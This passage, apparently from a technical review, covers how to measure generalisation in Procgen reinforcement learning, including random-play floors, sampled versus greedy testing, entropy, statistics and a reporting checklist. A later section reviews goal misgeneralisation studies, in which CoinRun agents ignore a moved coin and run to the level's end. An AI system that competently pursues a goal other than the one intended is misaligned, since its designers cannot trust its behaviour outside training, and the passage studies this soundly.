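A direct test would vary how much information about position the encoder keeps while holding the size of the linear layer constant. One way is to combine the 64 final maps into fewer maps before flattening. At double width, the following four designs all give the linear layer 64 inputs and 16,640 weights:

| Number of maps | Cells in each map | Information about position |
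|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | None beyond what the features contain |
| 16 | 2 by 2 | Which quarter of the image |
| 4 | 4 by 4 | Which sixteenth of the image |
| 1 | 8 by 8 | As detailed as with flattening |

If only the size of the layer matters, all four designs should generalise about equally well. If sensitivity to position matters, the designs with fewer, more detailed maps should do worse on held-out levels in fixed-view games and relatively better in centred ones. But these designs also keep fewer kinds of feature, which could lower their held-out scores regardless of position. Researchers would also need to compare training scores to check that the agents could still learn the game.

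A second test would remove positions but keep the large layer. The encoder could average each map, copy the average into all 64 cells and then flatten the maps. The linear layer would still have 4,096 inputs and 1,048,832 weights, but the inputs would contain only the information in the 64 averages. If this network generalised as well as Impoola, the number of weights could not explain Impoola's advantage. The researchers would have to tune the learning rate separately, because each unit in the layer would have 64 weights for each average instead of one, so a single update could change the output much more.

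Both tests should include translation-sensitivity maps for several games. Ideally, the researchers would also train each encoder on the same levels with both views.

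## Random baselines, action choice and other conditions for a meaningful gap

Keshari compared Procgen agents with random play because the generalisation gap does not measure how well an agent plays new levels. In Heist, agents with a wide gap did not measurably beat random play on new levels. The results also depended on how the agents chose their actions during the test.

Keshari trained PPO agents on eight games in the easy setting, with 200 training levels, 8 million steps and 16 parallel copies of the game. For each game, three agents used the standard IMPALA-CNN encoder and three used a variant that combines feature maps from all three of its blocks. Keshari also trained agents for 25 million steps on StarPilot, Heist and FruitBot, with 256 parallel copies of the game. After training, each agent played 384 episodes on its training levels and 384 on a set of 100 held-out levels.

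### The random floor

The random floor is the return of an agent that picks each of the 15 actions with equal probability. It takes only minutes to measure because nothing has to be trained. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments, recommends such baselines because comparing two algorithms does not show whether either is any good.

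Procgen's normalisation constants include a lower reference point, the return of an agent trained without seeing the screen. But each game and setting has only one such constant, so it cannot show whether the training levels happen to be easier than the held-out ones. Keshari therefore measured a lower reference point on both sets, using the same levels that the trained agents played.

In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out levels. A random agent has learned nothing, so this "gap" of 0.39 cannot be overfitting. Subtracting the floor $F$ from each return removes it:

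$$(R_{\text{train}} - F_{\text{train}}) - (R_{\text{test}} - F_{\text{test}}) = \text{Gap} - (F_{\text{train}} - F_{\text{test}})$$

The correction is imprecise because each Heist floor has a standard error of 0.24. The difference between the floors therefore has a standard error of about 0.34, so the measured difference of 0.39 could be chance. The floor is more useful for checking whether each return is better than random play. After 8 million steps, Heist agents scored 4.42 on their training levels, which is 1.27 above the held-out floor but only 0.88 above the training floor. The 0.88 difference was not statistically significant once Keshari allowed for testing eight games.

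### Sampling an action or taking the likeliest one

During training, a PPO agent samples each action from its policy's probabilities. In a test, the researcher can keep sampling or have the agent always take the most probable action (greedy play). If one action has a probability close to 1 in nearly every state, the two methods give almost the same behaviour. Otherwise, greedy play tests a different policy from the one that PPO trained.

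Keshari tested the same agents on the same held-out levels with both rules. The table shows their returns after 8 million steps.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
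| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the agents scored five times the random baseline when they sampled their actions and about half of it when they played greedily. This happened in all six runs. A researcher who tested only greedy play would conclude that the agents were worse than random on new levels.

The effect reverses in FruitBot, where greedy play scored higher in all six runs. Zisselman and colleagues point out that a single wrong action can be disastrous in some games, which makes exploring during a test risky. In FruitBot, an unlucky sideways move can steer the robot into an object that lowers its score. This may explain the reversal, but Keshari did not test that explanation. Because the effect differs in direction between games, no fixed correction can convert greedy scores into sampled ones.

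#### Why greedy play can be worse than random

One likely reason is that a greedy agent can get stuck. Suppose a Heist agent facing a wall gives a probability of 0.4 to walking into it and splits the other 0.6 among several actions that lead away, each less likely than 0.4. If it plays greedily, it walks into the wall, sees the same image and makes the same choice until time runs out. If it samples, it gets away in fewer than two attempts on average. Ghosh and colleagues found the same weakness in their guessing game, where the agent kept repeating a wrong guess.

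Another possibility is that the policy divides its probability among equivalent actions. Miner has three actions that move the robot left. If each has a probability of 0.2 and moving up has 0.25, greedy play moves up, although the total probability of moving left is 0.6.

Keshari tested this explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the likeliest group. The return was not significantly higher than with ordinary greedy play in any game, and it was still below the floor in Miner (0.47) and Heist (0.08). Splitting probability among equivalent actions is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. However, Keshari identified equivalent actions from random play, so the test may have grouped actions that have different effects in situations only a trained agent reaches. That could be why combining them lowered the StarPilot return from 17.89 to 14.70.

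#### The choice also changes the gap

After 8 million steps, the gap was 1.54 with sampling and 0.71 with greedy play in Heist, and 1.55 and 0.61 in Miner. Greedy play makes these agents seem to generalise better only because it lowers their training returns even more than their held-out returns. In Heist, the greedy agents scored 1.16 on training levels and 0.45 on held-out levels, both far below random play.

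### Longer training in Heist and StarPilot

The table compares the sampled returns from the shorter and longer runs, with the random floor in brackets.

| Game | Steps | Runs | Training return | Held-out return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 8 million | 6 | 4.42 (3.54) | 2.88 (3.15) | 1.54 |
| Heist | 25 million | 12 | 6.94 (3.54) | 3.00 (3.15) | 3.94 |
| StarPilot | 8 million | 6 | 18.12 (1.40) | 18.35 (1.67) | −0.23 |
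| StarPilot | 25 million | 18 | 29.98 (1.40) | 27.87 (1.67) | 2.11 |

Because Heist gives a reward of either 10 or nothing, its returns translate directly into success rates. After 25 million steps, the agents succeeded in 69% of attempts on their training levels, compared with 35% for random play. On held-out levels they succeeded in 30%, compared with 32% for random play. The gap between training and held-out levels was much wider in the longer runs, but the extra training did not measurably improve results on held-out levels.

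The agents may still have learned something that transfers to held-out levels. The 95% confidence interval for their success rate on those levels runs from 7 percentage points below random play to 4 points above it, which allows for a small benefit but not a large one, at least with this training method. Zisselman and colleagues' ExpGen solved 74% of new Heist levels, so better play is achievable.

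Keshari's weaker training settings are probably not the cause either. Raileanu and Fergus's PPO agents, trained with the standard settings, scored 7.1 on training levels and 2.5 on held-out levels, and the held-out score is also below Keshari's floor.

Heist also shows why a difference between two gaps can mislead. After 25 million steps, the gap was 1.06 larger for agents with the standard encoder than for those with the variant, and the difference was statistically significant. But neither group's held-out return was distinguishable from random play. The variant may have reduced memorisation, but this is weak evidence that it helped agents generalise.

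In StarPilot, the longer runs' return was 11.9 higher on training levels and 9.5 higher on held-out levels, so about four fifths of the improvement carried over. In Heist, about a twentieth of it carried over.

The longer runs also used 16 times as many copies of the game as the shorter runs, so PPO learned from larger batches but went through only 381 training cycles, compared with 1,953. Beukman and colleagues showed that the number of copies affects where PPO stops improving. The StarPilot gap may therefore be due to the longer training, the larger batches or both.

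### What published Procgen code does

Keshari's audit of twelve Procgen projects released between 2019 and 2025 also covered how agents choose actions in tests. Eleven of the projects test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with PPO or similar algorithms. None samples on one set of levels and plays greedily on the other, which would make the gap meaningless.

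However, nine of the eleven do not explicitly set the rule for choosing actions in the code that runs the test. Six reuse the sampling code from training, and three call a function that samples by default. Only UCB-DrAC and *Impoola* set the rule deliberately. A researcher who rewrites the test code, or copies it from a project where greedy play is normal, could easily change the rule without noticing and then compare the scores with published ones.

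Deep Q-learning estimates the value of each action rather than learning action probabilities, and the policy it trains is to take the action with the highest value. Trumpp and colleagues were therefore right to sample actions for PPO and choose them greedily for deep Q-learning.

Keshari audited the code but did not check whether published results came from exactly the same versions of it. The audit gives no reason to think that any particular published score is wrong.

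### Why policy entropy is a poor warning sign

Researchers often monitor a policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across the actions:

$$H = -\sum_{a=1}^{15} \pi(a)\,\ln \pi(a)$$

The entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$ if all 15 are equally likely. A high value near the end of training does not necessarily mean that the agent is still acting almost at random.

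In Procgen, much of the policy's entropy may have no effect on behaviour. If a Miner agent always moves left but divides its probability equally among the three leftward actions, its entropy is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, even though all three actions have the same effect. PPO's standard settings encourage this because they include a small entropy bonus, and spreading probability over equivalent actions increases the bonus without reducing the reward.

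Keshari looked for equivalent actions by copying 400 situations from each game and trying all 15 actions in each situation. Two actions counted as equivalent if they led to the same images and rewards over five steps. Between 32% and 66% of the policies' entropy came from spreading probability among such actions. Treating equivalent actions as one reduced the average entropy from 2.08 to 0.72 in Miner and from 2.57 to 1.69 in Heist.

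Keshari then tried using entropy as a warning sign, with a threshold of 2.0, which flagged six of the eight games. In four of these (FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball), the agents' held-out returns were clearly above the random floor. The BossFight result was inconclusive, and only in Heist did the agents look no better than random. Low entropy doesn't prove success either, since an agent that always walks into the same wall has an entropy of zero. Comparing the held-out return with the random floor directly tests whether an agent does better than random.

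### Statistics for comparing gaps

#### Independent runs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two training methods at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs roughly

$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which applies this calculation to the training of language models, found a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain would take 16 runs per method, and a 2-point gain would take 99.

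In Procgen, Keshari's returns on held-out Heist levels had a standard deviation of about 0.7 between runs after 25 million steps. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 30 runs per method to reliably detect an improvement of five percentage points in the success rate on new levels, or 0.5 in return. Most Procgen studies use three to ten runs per method.

Testing each agent on more episodes cannot replace training more agents. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which deep Q-learning fails badly in about 5% of training runs. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no failures, in which case the method would look better and more reliable than it is, however many episodes each agent played.

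#### Averages and intervals

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend using the interquartile mean to combine scores across games because a few extreme scores cannot dominate it. They calculate it from individual run scores rather than from each game's average.

An interquartile mean of generalisation gaps can leave out the games that matter most. In Raileanu and Fergus's PPO results, the mean normalised gap over the 16 games is 0.22. Dropping the four largest gaps (Maze, Heist, Jumper and Miner) and the four smallest reduces it to 0.15. Researchers who report the interquartile mean should therefore also report the gap in each game. They should calculate the gap for each run first, because separate interquartile means of the training and held-out scores can drop different runs.

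Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting an interval for the overall score, using the stratified bootstrap. If there are ten runs per game, a program draws ten at random for each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In their Atari tests, this worked well with ten runs per game but gave intervals that were too narrow with three.

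They applied these methods to the easy-setting results that Raileanu and Fergus had collected, with ten runs per game. For each claimed improvement, they estimated how likely the new method was to beat the old one on a randomly chosen game. For several claims, this probability was only 50–70%, where 50% would mean that neither method was more likely to win. For UCB-DrAC against prioritised level replay, it was 40–50%. This measure ignores the size of the improvements, so a method can have a higher average score and still lose in most games.

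#### Testing many games

If a researcher tests eight games separately at the 5% level and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. With all 16 games it is 56%. Keshari used Holm's correction, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest. With eight games, the smallest must be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7 and so on, and the process stops at the first failure.

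After the correction, the results for BigFish and BossFight were no longer significant, although both games had average held-out returns above the floor in all six runs. In BigFish, agents with the standard encoder averaged 1.22 and those with the variant averaged 4.42, so the overall average of 2.82 was not typical of either group. More runs with each encoder would settle whether both kinds of agent can beat random play.

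Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether, because such tests encourage researchers to sort results into real and unreal. They prefer intervals, which also show how large an effect might be. Keshari reports both significance tests and intervals.

#### Which levels the agent happens to play

Procgen chooses different test levels each time unless the researcher fixes the seed. Keshari therefore fixed three random draws of 128 episodes and used them for every agent and for the random baseline. In the comparison of encoders on Heist, the p-value for the difference in held-out return ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 depending on the draw, so a researcher who used only one draw could have reported either a significant difference or none.

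Averaging over the draws makes each agent's score more precise, but 12 agents tested on three draws each still give only 12 independent results. Treating all 36 scores as independent could make the standard error look 40% smaller than it is.

Comparisons are more precise when both methods play the same levels, so Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for the agent and the game. If the two share a seed, a larger network draws more random numbers for its starting weights, which changes the random numbers left for the game.

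### Limits of Keshari's study

Most of the agents were far from fully trained. Their mean normalised score on held-out levels after 8 million steps was 0.19, whereas Raileanu and Fergus's agents averaged 0.37 on the same eight games after a standard run. Keshari's training code also left out the usual rescaling of rewards. With more training, a policy may come to favour one action strongly, which would reduce the difference between sampling and greedy play. In Heist, that difference was still large after 25 million steps, when greedy agents scored 0.92 on held-out levels and sampling agents scored 3.00.

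The study covers one algorithm and half of the Procgen games, with only six runs for most of them. Keshari chose the statistical tests after seeing a first set of results, but before running the final analysis. The comparison between games cannot show that high entropy causes the two rules to diverge, because the games differ in many other ways.

Random play is also easy to beat. In Dodgeball, the agents' held-out return of 1.09 was significantly above the random return of 0.47, but Cobbe and colleagues' agent scored 1.5 without seeing the screen. An agent that beats random play has learned something that works on new levels, but possibly only a simple habit.

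### A reporting checklist

A study that reports a generalisation gap should give:

- the setting, the number of training levels and steps, and the number of copies of the game
- the training and held-out returns behind the gap, measured on the same finished agents
- the random floor on both sets of levels and, if possible, the return of an agent that cannot see the screen
- the rule for choosing actions, which must be the same on both sets
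- the test levels, the number of episodes and the seed used to draw them
- the number of independent training runs, with an interval for the gap
- the result for each game as well as the average
- the statistical tests, chosen in advance, and any correction for testing several games

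## What held-out levels from the same generator do not test

Held-out Procgen levels differ from training levels only in the choices that the generator makes at random. Anything the generator keeps the same in every level is also the same in the test. An agent can therefore rely on a pattern that exists only because of how the generator works and still score as well on new levels as on training levels. Researchers have found such shortcuts by changing the game itself after training.

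### Moving the coin

In every standard CoinRun level, the coin is at the far right, so an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to collect the coin or to reach the end of the level. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) tested which goal PPO agents learn. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 standard levels in the hard setting, then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach.

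The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting it only when they bumped into it by chance. They still avoided enemies and obstacles. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designer intended.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested a trained agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a simple program that always moved right and jumped at random. The agent's small advantage may come from its ability to avoid hazards.

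Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom work for Aligned AI, raised the figure to 71.7% with a proprietary algorithm. It compared images from the changed levels with images from training and produced two possible goals. The result is not zero-shot, because a person then chose the right goal and the agent trained on the changed levels for another 100,000 steps.

Koch and colleagues also found that the original agent's value network predicted much higher returns near the end of a level, and that whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference. They then let the character pass through the wall at the end. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the value network's prediction was highest just before the wall. The agent had apparently learned a policy of moving right and a value function that associated the wall with reward.

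It is debatable whether the agent made a mistake. Nothing in the training levels favours the coin over the end of the level, and another designer might have wanted the agent to reach the end. Koch and colleagues accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to choose the coin, but reply that this ambiguity makes the problem hard, because realistic tasks also contain patterns that coincide with the reward in training but not afterwards.

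### Why the gap stays small

An agent's total loss of return on changed levels has two parts:

$$R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{changed}} = (R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{held-out}}) + (R_{\text{held-out}} - R_{\text{changed}})$$

The generalisation gap is the loss on unseen levels of the same game. Researchers can measure the further loss when the game changes only by changing it. In the original CoinRun experiments, the gap had almost disappeared by 16,000 training levels. Koch and colleagues used six times as many, so a test on held-out levels from the same generator would probably have shown almost no gap, even though the agents were ignoring the coin.

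A few levels with the coin elsewhere may not be enough to correct the agent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still fall short on the right one. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the levels are distinguishing. An agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the rest, so

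$$V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{wrong goal}} \le \alpha.$$

If 1% of levels distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible return can therefore produce an agent with either goal. The expected loss is the same on held-out levels from the same distribution, so it cancels out of the gap between training and held-out return.

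### How many unusual levels are enough?

Koch and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The more often the coin was placed randomly, the less often the agents ran past it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that 2% was enough to prevent this failure. But a reader commenting on a blog post about the experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, read the graph as showing a drop to about a third. The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when the coin was placed randomly more often. A small share of unusual levels may therefore weaken the shortcut before the agent becomes good at finding the coin.

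*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level could also collect coins anywhere else in it.

The share of unusual, or "distinguishing", levels that agents need varies between games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze games and varied the share of these levels from 0.001% to 10%. The agents trained on newly generated levels in every cycle, so they had little chance to memorise them.

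| Game | Usual training level | Wrong goal | Share needed with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | Collect keys, even when there are too few chests to use them on | About 10% |

Methods related to prioritised level replay favour levels where the agent's return is furthest below the best possible. If an agent has learned the wrong goal, these will often be distinguishing levels, so it practises them more. In Cheese in the Corner, all the tested methods of this kind produced the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing.

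Replay cannot select a kind of level that the generator never produces, so it would not help in standard CoinRun. A method that also edits levels can create the missing kind if its edits can move the coin. Estimating the best possible return is also difficult. In Keys and Chests, an editing method that based this estimate on the agent's own attempts did worse than standard training.

### Colour or shape?

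Koch and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow gem placed at random in a maze. When given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went to the star. The training mazes varied the gem's position but never its colour or shape, so the agent's behaviour in them could not show whether it was following colour or shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, with a new maze in every episode. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. The agents' choices usually depended more on shape than on colour.

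The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents also continued to favour features of their first target after training on a second. The two studies used different objects and training procedures, so their results do not give a general rule about colour and shape.

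### Atari games made easier

A lower score on a changed game could simply mean that the game has become harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to avoid this problem by making Atari games easier, changing values in the console's memory while a game was running. In one version of Freeway, the cars stand still while the player's chicken crosses the road.

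Earlier work found that Pong agents use the opponent's position to return the ball, which a person would hardly need to do, and that they do worse if the opponent is hidden or behaves differently. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Saliency maps had not revealed this reliance, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. In one of the new variations, the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent.

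Blüml and colleagues compared people and agents on one variation of each of 15 games. People practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. Their scores rose on 13 of the variations, while the agents' scores fell on most of them. The best standard agent, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

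The comparison exaggerates the general difference between people and agents, because the researchers chose variations on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do as well or better. People, unlike the agents, could also keep learning while they played the variation. Across a broader set of 32 variations, IMPALA's average score was well below its score on the original games but still above the level of an expert human player.

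The agents had also trained on only one version of each game. Their failures show that a high score on the training game is weak evidence of flexible skill, but agents trained on many Procgen levels might not fail as badly.

### Shifted objects in Crafter

Crafter, a survival game about gathering resources and making tools, is a closer comparison because it generates a new map for every episode. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained agents for a million steps and changed how often the agents met certain objects. The score combines the agent's success rates on 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, and the results are averages over ten runs.

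PPO scored almost the same in training (10.4) and in the test (10.3) when the maps came from the same distribution. The researchers then gave common objects, including trees, cows and zombies, four possible appearances, and used only the last three in the test. The table compares PPO with an agent that uses attention to pick out relevant image patches.

| Share of first appearance in training | Share of each other appearance | PPO: training | PPO: test | Attention: training | Attention: test |
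|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 76% | 8% | 9.9 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| 88% | 4% | 10.1 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| 94% | 2% | 10.9 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| 97% | 1% | 10.5 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 100% | 0% | 10.5 | 7.3 | 11.1 | 8.0 |

PPO lost about 30% of its score when the test appearances were completely new, and seeing each of them 1% of the time during training did not help. The attention agent made better use of rare examples, but it also lost more than a quarter of its score without any.

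Stanić and colleagues also changed the number of objects. PPO agents trained in worlds with twice the usual resources and about half the usual enemies scored 12.4 in those worlds and 10.4 in the standard world. Agents trained in the standard world scored about 10.3, so the standard world's greater difficulty can explain the whole drop.

Agents trained with four times the resources and about a quarter of the enemies scored 13.1 in training and 8.8 in the standard world. Agents trained in the standard world scored 1.5 points higher there, so about a third of the 4.3-point drop came from training under different conditions.

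Scores fell most, from 14.6 to 3.0, when agents moved from the easiest worlds to the hardest. The hardest worlds had about a sixteenth of the resources and at least 15 times as many enemies. Stanić and colleagues did not report scores for agents trained in the hardest worlds, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to difficulty alone.

### What a seed cannot control

A Procgen researcher can choose the seeds but cannot use them to specify how test levels differ from training levels. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that this leaves only one meaningful choice, the number of training levels. To test whether agents can cope with more enemies than they met in training, a researcher would have to label the generated levels or go into the generator's code. Labels would not help a researcher vary the coin's position in CoinRun, because no seed changes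 it.

The survey recommends that researchers control the important factors in a level and leave the details to a generator. Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional game, generates its layouts but lets researchers set visual features. MiniHack, a toolkit for building grid-based games, lets researchers describe a whole level or leave parts of it to the generator.

Researchers can use this control to separate several kinds of test. In the survey's example, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 and gravity fixed at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 and friction fixed at 1.

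| Test | Friction | Gravity | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.5 | 1 | Nothing outside the training range |
| New combination | 0.5 | 0.9 | The two values have not occurred together |
| Extrapolation | 1.1 | 1.5 | Both values are outside the training range |

According to the survey, we should not expect standard reinforcement learning to succeed at every test of this kind. An agent has no reason to respond correctly to a value unlike any it has seen, unless it has prior knowledge or can adapt during the test. Researchers can also control only the factors they have thought of, so a shortcut nobody suspects may go unnoticed.

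Holding out whole games or types of task, as RLVE did with language models, changes even more at once because the task itself is new. This tests a broader kind of generalisation, but makes a low score harder to trace to a single cause.

### What the standard test does well

When training and held-out levels come from the same distribution, the gap in performance between them is easier to interpret. Apart from chance, the two sets differ only in that the agent has trained on one of them. A large gap is therefore good evidence of overfitting to the training levels, whereas a drop on changed levels may also reflect a harder game or unfamiliar images.

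Agents still do badly on this narrower test, as PPO's results in the easy setting show. The survey recommends that all reinforcement-learning research, including work that is not about generalisation, at least test agents on held-out levels.

The standard test also helps researchers interpret results on changed levels. Koch and colleagues note that goal misgeneralisation can occur only after varied training has given an agent robust skills. If an agent cannot find its way through a new maze with the cheese in its usual corner, researchers can infer little about which goal it has learned from its failure to reach cheese elsewhere.
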